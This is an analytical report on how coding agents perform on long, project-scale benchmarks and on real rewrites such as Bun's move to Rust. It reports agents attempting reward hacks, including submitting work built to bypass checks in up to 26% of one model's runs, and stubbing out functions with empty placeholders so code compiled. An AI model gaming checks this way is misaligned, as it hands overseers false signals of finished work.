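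Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. Each combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but this overstates how much the agents did, because the median was 7.6 million and the models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens. The rest was mostly the record of earlier work, which the scaffold feeds back to the model at every step. Within each task, the runs that used the most tokens passed slightly less often than those that used the fewest.

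In 13.8% of the runs the agent took at least one step towards reward hacking, and in 10.2% it submitted work designed to bypass the checks. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. None of these submissions passed, but with weaker defences they could have raised the overall success rate by up to ten percentage points, so scores on tasks this long are reliable only if the checks are strong.

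### Other ways to set and grade a project

NL2Repo-Bench gives an agent a description of a Python library and no starting code, and the agent has to write the entire repository. A typical human version is about 3,000 lines long. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent passed 40.2% of the tests on average across the 104 tasks, and that no agent completed more than five repositories.

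Like RoadmapBench, SWE-EVO builds its tasks from version upgrades. It has 48 Python tasks, which on average touch about 21 files and are checked by 874 tests each. The instructions come directly from the release notes. This is closer to the vague requests that engineers often get, but Xu and colleagues point out that SWE-EVO's makers did not check the notes against the tests. An agent can therefore fail because the notes left something out, which was also a problem with SWE-bench.

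*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks of four kinds: building from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring code. An average task has over 15,000 lines of code and takes an expert more than 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. As in SWE-bench, some tests check the new work and others check that existing functions still work. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, passed both sets of tests on 16.7% of its attempts. Agents preserved over 98% of existing behaviour by the step score, but they still broke something in 12% to 30% of cases, depending on the model.

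Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, give partial credit. They divide each of 46 tasks into subtasks, score each subtask from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average:

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *r* is the score on a subtask and *w* is its weight. An agent that fully completes three of five equally weighted subtasks, scores 0.8 on the fourth and fails the last has an *R* of 0.76. Li and colleagues count a task as passed if its *R* reaches 0.95. The best of 17 models, xAI's Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of tasks and completed 19.6% perfectly. Many of the tasks are games or scientific analyses, so the benchmark measures persistence at a computer terminal more than the ability to build software.

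Partial credit separates agents that nearly finish from those that make little progress. Of the 782 runs, 6.4% passed and 30.8% achieved almost nothing. The other 62.8% fell in between and would count as failures under SWE-bench's rule. The pass rate still matters more to a company deciding whether it can leave an agent alone with a project, because somebody has to find and finish whatever is missing from a partial result.

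Low scores on these benchmarks also partly reflect how their makers chose the tasks. Feng and colleagues started with 958 university assignments and 50 workflows from real jobs, ran OpenAI's Codex agent on them, and discarded those it handled well. Li and colleagues adjusted their tasks until DeepSeek V4 Pro found them difficult. A score of 16.7% therefore does not estimate the share of two-day projects that an agent can complete. Differences between models' scores on the same tasks are more informative than the scores themselves.

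### How quickly the scores go out of date

| Benchmark | Best score in the published results | Among the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| LongCLI-Bench | 16.7% | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex |
| RoadmapBench | 39.1% | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | under 30% | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 28.3% | Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |

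Newer models have overtaken those in the first four rows. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, both ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Nobody can convert these index points into a RoadmapBench score, but the models of autumn 2026 would probably score higher than 39.1%. The Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench results, including the 28.3%, were incomplete even when the October version of the paper appeared, because Li and colleagues tested no Claude model.

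SWE-bench Verified shows that a slowdown in scores can be misleading. Eighteen months after the benchmark's release, the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in the previous six months. It passed 95% within the next four months, although contamination may account for part of that rise.

The project-scale benchmarks are too new for a comparable history, but successive models from the same company give some idea of the pace. On RoadmapBench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 32.2% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 resolved 39.1%. Each model had one attempt per task, so each figure has a standard error of about 4.5 points and the gain could be partly due to chance. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 passed one of the 46 tasks, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed seven each. Grok 4.20 passed none and Grok 4.5 passed 13.

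Strict grading may explain some of these jumps. Li and colleagues counted 50 runs that passed and 90 near misses that scored between 0.75 and 0.95. If a slightly better model turned all the near misses into passes, the pass rate across all runs would rise from 6.4% to 18%. Scores on whole-project benchmarks could therefore rise quickly without a large change in underlying ability.

Fable 5 provides some evidence of such a climb. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says the model's lead grows as tasks become longer and more complex. Fable 5 took first place on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 very long tasks, with the biggest jump since the benchmark's release. It worked productively for close to 20 hours on many of those tasks. RoadmapBench stops an agent after two hours and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench after 90 minutes, so their results may understate what such a model can do with more time.

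### Is a long project more than many short steps?

Low scores on long projects could come from ordinary errors adding up, even if agents have no special weakness at long work. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, every step must succeed, and failures are independent, its chance of finishing a 100-step project is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%.

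In this model, small gains in reliability let an agent finish much longer projects. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the agent has an even chance of finishing a project of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance with 693 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of project the agent can handle, so steady improvement at short tasks would be enough to keep the time horizon growing.

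Peng and colleagues propose a test of whether this is the whole story. An evaluator first starts the agent at each stage of a project with all the earlier stages correctly completed, and measures how often it succeeds at that stage. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate for the whole project. The evaluator then has the same agent do the project from beginning to end, and calculates what Peng and colleagues call the horizon residual:

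Γ = ln(*P*expected / *P*observed)

Suppose an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time. The expected rate for completing all four is 0.8 to the power of 4, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A value near zero would mean that compounding accounts for the result, while a positive value would mean that the full project was harder than expected from the success rates of its separate stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* is a position paper and does not run this test, but it cites two experiments that come close.

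ChainSWE is the more informative one. It has 304 bugs, grouped into 100 chains of related bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Their earlier work had made the later bugs harder to fix. Failures adding up over a chain cannot explain the drop, because they would leave fewer chains free of failures without changing the success rate per bug.

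In the other experiment, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or higher on milestones attempted separately, but the best score was 38% when they had to keep developing the same code. Part of this gap may come from failures compounding across milestones that depend on each other. Peng and colleagues warn that nobody has multiplied the separate results along the chain of dependencies to check.

It is less clear why earlier work hinders later work. A mistake may break code that a later step relies on, or the growing record of the work may distract the model. In SWE-Marathon, one scaffold sometimes had to summarise its record to save space. None of the 71 runs in which it did so passed, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. But a run that is going badly also tends to last longer and need summarising, so the summaries may result from failure rather than cause it.

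Simple multiplication can also underestimate how many tasks an agent completes. Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the individual targets in RoadmapBench, so if each task had five independent targets, it should have resolved about 17% of the tasks. It resolved 39.1%, probably because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that passes every target in half the tasks and 40% of the targets in the other half also averages 70%, but it would complete just over half the tasks. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying within each task before averaging.

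The 37% figure also depends on the agent never repairing a mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage, only one step in 1,000 does lasting harm, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. If it corrects only half, the chance is 61%. The chance still falls as the number of steps grows, and an agent that corrects nine out of ten mistakes is back at 37% after 1,000 steps.

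Agents on SWE-Marathon were poor at this kind of checking. Desai and colleagues studied 526 failures on ten of the tasks and found signs of inadequate checking in all but two. One agent stopped work on the C compiler with 778 of 780 visible tests passing and received no credit. Another wrote its own test program and counted 34,212 passes and no failures, but then failed the official tests, which included invalid inputs that its own program had wrongly accepted.

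Letting agents see their test results and try again may not be enough. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, this improved scores only slightly, while a plan or guidance from a person helped much more.

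## Why passing tests differs from doing the job

In nearly all the measurements so far, a program checks whether an agent has succeeded. At a company, a person reads the work and judges whether it solves the company's actual problem and whether colleagues will be able to change it next year. Critics of benchmarks argue that these two assessments differ so much that automatic scores overstate how ready agents are for real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists automatic scoring among five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. METR partly agrees, and found in its original time-horizon paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. The size of the difference matters greatly to forecasters because extrapolating a test score only predicts when agents will pass tests.

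### From passing to merging

METR's *Research Update* (2025) assesses the same code on both passing tests and doing the job. METR took 18 tasks that maintainers had already finished in two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about eight million lines, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The tasks had taken the maintainers 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own versions.

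One job was to write a function that cuts text at given positions, counting visible characters so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. The maintainers' 26 tests check what the function returns, such as "hel" for the first three letters of "hello". They don't check for the documentation, new tests and consistent style that the maintainers also expect. Tests like these also can't detect that the agent's code was more than twice as long as the maintainers' code.

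The agent passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the project could not accept any of them without substantial extra work. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault METR looked for.

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
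| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the code that passed was hardly better than the code that failed. The difference came from the scoring, not from unusually hard jobs. On METR's time-horizon chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about an hour, so 38% on jobs averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what we would expect.

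METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed the tests, or about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job. That is a very rough estimate by people who did not write the original code. If it is right, the agent was already useful but still left work for somebody on every job.

The study's weak point is that only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests. If half of all such submissions were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about one time in 16. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR expected better scaffolds and prompts to improve the results.

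In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) asked maintainers themselves to judge pull requests written by AI. A pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer can merge into the main version of the program or turn down. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Their merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have turned down roughly half of the pull requests that passed SWE-bench's tests.

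Maintainers are inconsistent, and some would reject good code from anyone, so METR used human-written pull requests as a baseline. Suppose maintainers accept 80% of good human changes and 40% of the agents' changes that pass the tests. Dividing 40 by 80 gives 50%, which is fairer than the raw 40% because it doesn't count the maintainers' own strictness against the agents. METR's "roughly half" already includes this kind of adjustment.

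The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job. The first is a matter of taste, but more thorough tests could have caught the other two. Benchmark makers could therefore narrow the gap by writing better tests.

METR does not call the result a fundamental limit. The agents, which date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually can. But someone has to review the work to provide that feedback. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80 of 100 bug reports and half of those fixes are acceptable. The company then has 40 good fixes, 40 unacceptable fixes that pass the tests, and 20 obvious failures. It has to review all 80 passing fixes to find the good ones, so the agent's apparent successes take more of its attention than the failures.

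### Work without an answer key

Bug fixes come with tests, but when Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements in November 2026, they also included work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to use. This is somewhat like software architecture, because the designer has to decide what is worth building and foresee how it could go wrong before seeing any results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

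The designs have nevertheless improved. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a busy researcher would choose to run, which is roughly Faisal's view. There are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz said this kind of work is much harder to study, and especially to quantify.

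### The tasks employees hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the agents' estimated rates of success without human help. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

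Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Ease of checking doesn't seem to fully explain this gap, because inference code is fairly easy to check. An engineer can compare its output with that of the old version and measure its speed. The inference tasks may have been longer, or the existing code harder to understand. Either way, the 25% figure is more relevant to large software projects than the 79%.

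Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Researchers may spend heavily even on agents that often fail, because an agent that fails three times out of four can still be worth running if the fourth result saves a day of an expensive researcher's time and the failures are easy to recognise.

Human help raises agents' success rate substantially. In earlier OpenAI data, from the summer of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If agents were finishing about a quarter of such tasks unaided by then, roughly midway between the March and October figures, they were finishing more than half when help was allowed. Needing one correction in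 an afternoon matters little when a researcher is already there, but it is a more serious problem for a project that is supposed to run unattended for months.

These rates come from everyday use, so the tasks differed between March and October. Researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running tasks as the year went on, which would make the rates understate the improvement. But researchers may also have learned which tasks suit an agent and kept the others for themselves, which would make the rates overstate it. They rarely delegated high-level planning, so OpenAI's figures provide very little evidence of how well agents do it.

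### Why tests matter for training

The usual explanation for the gap is that tests are useful for training models as well as measuring them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If a model tries a repair 16 times and four attempts pass the tests, training strengthens whatever those four attempts did. Some of it was irrelevant or even harmful, but over a very large number of attempts the effects of chance average out and the useful habits remain. This requires a grader that is quick, inexpensive to run and usually right, which a good set of tests provides.

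Now suppose the same model proposes 16 designs for a retailer's ordering system. Most would probably work on the first day. The differences would appear two years later, when the retailer expands into another country and one design needs a week of changes while another needs six months. To score the designs properly, a company would have to build all 16, keep them running through the same two years, and then work out which of hundreds of early decisions had caused the trouble.

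Training models to pass tests can also widen the gap. METR warned in 2025 that pushing up automatic scores may encourage reward hacking and may not make agents correspondingly more productive, because the scores leave out much of what people care about. For example, training that doesn't reward clear documentation is unlikely to improve a model's ability to write it.

This argument is convincing about why tests helped first, but less so about what happens next, because AI companies can look for substitutes for tests. For example, a company could give an agent an early version of a program, followed by the requests its users made over the following years, and see how well the agent's early choices hold up. The chains of related bugs in ChainSWE are a small version of this idea.

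Another option is to use a language model as the grader. METR considers it important whether model judges can give useful feedback on work without a right answer. If they can, the gap METR found is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. The evidence from November is not encouraging, because models were worse than people at rating arguments. A judge that mistakes a weak argument for a strong one would reward the wrong habits in training.

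A judge can notice missing documentation without having good taste. Most of the faults in METR's 2025 table are similarly easy to notice, and METR suggests that each might be fairly easy to fix individually, for example by telling the agent what it forgot. So agents could well meet maintainers' standards for documentation and formatting soon, while their judgement about the structure of a large system stays unreliable for longer.

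Skills learned on checkable work may also carry over to other work without special training. An agent that has debugged thousands of programs has seen many bad designs and may have learned to avoid some of them. MIT Technology Review's account of METR's results, which Newsroom America summarises, centres on how far this transfer goes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

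### A lag or a ceiling?

The lack of quick feedback could stop agents from improving at hard-to-check work while their test scores keep rising, or it could only delay the improvement. METR leaned towards a delay in 2025 because its agent was already making decent, if incomplete, progress on documentation and code quality. Success on OpenAI's internal tasks and the grades for METR's evaluation designs have both risen since then, which supports that view. These results rule out a limit at the 2025 level, but there could still be a higher one.

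OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the lag because they report success by task length, as METR's chart does. This estimate uses the geometric midpoints of the shorter and longer bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as their typical task lengths. METR's formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates are just enough to calculate both.

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
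|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The internal horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's extended suite. At 80%, it barely changed. Naam, who uses the 80% rate, concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening quickly, and Faisal puts the increase at roughly threefold since June. The size of the increase depends heavily on the success rate used. METR's trend would have multiplied the horizon by 3.9 between March and October, so at 50% the gap grew by a factor of only about 1.5.

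The 80% figures are also much more sensitive to small changes in the data, because both bands are far longer than 16 minutes and the calculation extends the curve well beyond the data. If the October rate in the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only a few minutes. Still, the pattern may be real. If agents fail some tasks regardless of length, for example because the request is vague or they lack information, they will get better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. This would limit their reliability, though clearer requests could raise the limit.

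On version 1.1 of METR's suite, the best models passed a two-hour horizon with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and reached 3.6 hours with GPT-5 that August. A horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes therefore corresponds to about May 2025, some 17 months before agents reached it on OpenAI's internal tasks. The same comparison for March 2026 gives a lag of only about 13 months, which would mean that the lag on real work is growing.

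Much of this could be due to differences in how METR and OpenAI measure hours. METR times newcomers to the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to employees who know their own systems. If a newcomer takes three times as long, 2 hours 13 minutes of an employee's work counts as almost seven hours on METR's scale. The models METR tested reached that level around the end of 2025, which would reduce the lag to about ten months. On the same assumption, the lag was about nine months in March, so it has hardly changed. A lag of 10 to 17 months is a reasonable estimate for research and engineering tasks of up to a day, but it is unclear whether the lag is growing.

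The maintainer study also has two series, test scores and merge rates, but the gap between them is in percentage points, so converting it into time depends on how fast scores rise. A gap of 24 points is eight months of progress at three points a month, or two years at one point a month, the pace of the best SWE-bench Verified scores in late 2025. METR also found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than scores, which would mean the lag is growing, but daily.dev describes this as one of the study's weaker findings.

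No estimate is possible yet for METR's evaluation-design task, because the task has only two verbal grades, given a year apart, and no automatically scored version to compare them with.

Some experiments let agents face slower and messier consequences. 80,000 Hours describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It considers these odd projects the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean and messy work. None of them tests whether a large program stays easy to change. A test of whether an agent's designs hold up for three years, if started today, would end in late 2029, and its results would apply to a model from 2026.

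## What people still do when agents build large programs

Agents still fail many ordinary work tasks, but they have also written some very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, into the programming language Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) gives GitHub's account of a similar translation of the software that runs its own coding agent. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) reports an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, from scratch.

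| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 535,000 lines of Zig | A working program in TypeScript | No code |
| Result | About 780,000 lines of Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 100,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | Two weeks |
| Cost of running the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Cost per line of the result | 21 cents | 15 cents | 20 cents |

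Lines of code are a poor measure of value, but the similar costs suggest that writing code has become a fairly small part of the expense of a large program. All three accounts come from companies that sell coding agents (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025), so they may overstate what the agents did, but they are still useful because they describe in some detail what people had to do.

### Translating Bun

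Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, chose the goal of rewriting it from Zig into Rust. Zig leaves programmers to release memory that the program no longer needs, and forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, had caused repeated leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner had considered a rewrite unrealistic because it would take a small team about a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. Sumner then spent a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do it, without expecting it to work.

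Sumner also chose the structure, and mostly kept the old one. The Rust version had to read like a direct translation so that the team could still maintain it. Improvements to the design would come later. About three hours of conversation with the model produced a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory has to last. They tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

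Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before they could run any tests. Two days after the first full automated test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

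For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The compiler couldn't detect this because empty functions compile without errors. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

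The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and over a million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it worked on the new version without changes. The agents didn't delete or skip any tests, and before merging the code, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig program had a necessary step inside a statement that checks for errors. Zig runs that statement in every version of the program, but Rust runs its equivalent only in versions for developers, so the version for users skipped the step. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used at least 2,048. As a result, the new program could handle only about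 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

The Rust version seems to be an improvement. It fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version and runs common workloads 2% to 5% faster. Anthropic has used it inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Nobody has tested that estimate, but even if it is several times too high, one person supervised in 11 days work that would otherwise have taken months.

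### GitHub's gradual replacement

Sumner, who had translated another program by hand years earlier, preferred to change everything at once, partly to avoid writing temporary code. GitHub instead replaced its TypeScript piece by piece, using an interface that let the old and new parts work together. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub added the new code in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while continuing to release new versions.

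That is an average of about 6,250 lines per pull request, well above the roughly 3,700 lines changed in the median RoadmapBench upgrade. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, reading all the new code once would take 2,000 hours, or three or four people working full time for the whole 14.5 weeks. GitHub's reviewers either put in a great deal of work or, more likely, read some parts closely and relied on tests for the rest.

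*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the project to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. The token bill excludes salaries, including for time spent reviewing the code, and the earlier work of designing the program. Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), describes the project more carefully, saying that one developer did most of the work in a few months while the rest of the team kept adding to the program. Toub estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two before agents existed.

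The translation also had a limited scope. GitHub (2026) announced in August that the command-line version of Copilot now runs on the Rust software and is significantly faster, but its terminal interface is still in TypeScript.

### A compiler from nothing

Nicholas Carlini gave the agents more freedom. Carlini specified that the compiler should compile Linux, optimise its output and support several kinds of processor, and fixed a few features of the internal design, but left the details to the agents. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel without internet access, and none was in charge. Each usually picked the next most obvious problem and claimed it by writing a small text file, so no other agent would start on it.

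Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the agents' working environment. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes the agents made, and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so Carlini set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

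This approach stopped working when the agents reached Linux. With a test suite, each agent could work on a separate failure, but compiling the core of Linux is one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini got round this with a new test program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the program recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. Halving the selection each time would find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. This let each agent look for a different fault.

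The finished compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. It also relies on GCC to produce the code for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that step is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features.

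We would expect this from a program with a weak structure, but the model was also older than the one Sumner used, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from leaving the design to agents. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed (summarised in Willison, 2026). Lattner thinks AI automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

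### Where the right answers came from

In all three projects, the agents had an external way to check whether the program was right. The Bun and GitHub projects each had tests and a working version of the same program. The C compiler had no earlier version, but C is thoroughly documented, and GCC can produce a correct result for almost any C program. Although the agents wrote the compiler's code "from nothing", people had already spent decades settling what a C compiler should do.

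A business that replaces an old program also has to know which of the program's behaviors matter. Downie began moving a blogging program of about 40,000 lines to a newer framework in 2017. Old web addresses still had to lead to the right pages, existing themes and feeds had to keep working, and users had to be able to log in with their old passwords. If no test covered the old passwords, an agent could pass every test and still lock out every user. Someone has to think of that test, or the old program has to be available for comparison.

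In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research piece on easily checked tasks, estimated that the 50% time horizon was somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check automatically and need no new ideas. This was about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's suite, and Greenblatt thought a gap of more than 100 times was plausible. Greenblatt had previously expected a gap of about four times.

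The figures are reasonably consistent. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a third to a half as long as on METR's suite, or four to six hours. The model's horizon would then be 40 to 60 times as long on the easiest tasks to check as on ordinary work. OpenAI's later figures imply an internal horizon of under an hour that March, so the gap may have been even larger.

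Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon to be much shorter, at hours or days. The shorter horizon matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a company can see which attempts failed and try again. If attempts were independent, two attempts with a 50% chance of success each would give at least one success 75% of the time.

Greenblatt thinks a check that is easy to run helps agents more while they work than it does in training. Agents do best on tasks they can check themselves, worse on tasks that only the AI company can check, and worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check, and the first drop is larger than the second. If Greenblatt is right, building a good check for an existing agent may help more than waiting for a better model. Much of Carlini's effort went into building such checks.

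A check helps less when agents can't improve a program in small steps. Greenblatt's examples are systems that run on many machines at once and software that depends on difficult algorithms. A fault in the first kind may appear only when two messages arrive in an unusual order, and fixing it may require a different design. Much other software consists of many fairly dull jobs that agents can finish one by one.

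In Greenblatt's own trials, agents did especially well at replacing existing software. In one of the two large projects, they matched or nearly matched a commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would help a lot, because agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. This suggests that such projects need only a little human time, but that it is hard to eliminate entirely.

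### The case that engineers will keep their jobs

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that this division of work will last. It divides software development into deciding what to build, executing that decision and delivering the result. AI makes execution cheaper, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone will not automate the other two parts. For a retailer's ordering system, deciding what to build includes settling what happens when a customer returns half an order. Delivering the system includes moving live orders to it without losing any, and taking responsibility if some are lost.

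The time agents can save depends on how much of a team's work is writing code. Suppose a team spends 30% of its time deciding what to build, 40% writing code, and 30% reviewing and releasing it. If agents wrote the code instantly, the team would still need 60% of the original time, so it could produce about 1.7 times as much software. If lower costs led customers to want twice as much, the company would need more people than before.

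Narayanan and Kapoor examine layoffs that companies or journalists attributed to AI. Block, a financial technology company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February, citing new ways of working with AI. But its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, and it was under heavy financial pressure. Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April after an activist investor had demanded lower costs. The cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented reality division, whereas cuts due to AI would more likely have affected programmers across the company. Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, but its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with them.

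They also cite surveys that suggest such explanations are common. In one, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

New York State asks companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it, and by late May 2026 only one had. That company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2%. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, such as bad publicity, but some of those reasons would also have stopped them from blaming AI in the press.

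All this is good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs of software engineers by the middle of 2026. It is much weaker evidence for the title's claim that it "won't". In March, OpenAI's agents were completing only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which means few companies could have replaced their engineers even if they had wanted to. People who expect agents to take over deciding and delivering in 2029 would also have predicted few layoffs so far.

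Narayanan and Kapoor consider layoffs a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because companies that adopt AI tend to hire more slowly rather than dismiss experienced staff, whose knowledge makes AI useful. Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, cites Stanford figures that fit this. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and it comes from reduced hiring. Voss also cites a SignalFire report that entry-level hiring at large technology companies has fallen 65% since 2019. Some of that fall must have other causes, because useful coding agents did not exist for most of the period. But engineers' share of all hiring rose from 46% to 55%, according to the same report.

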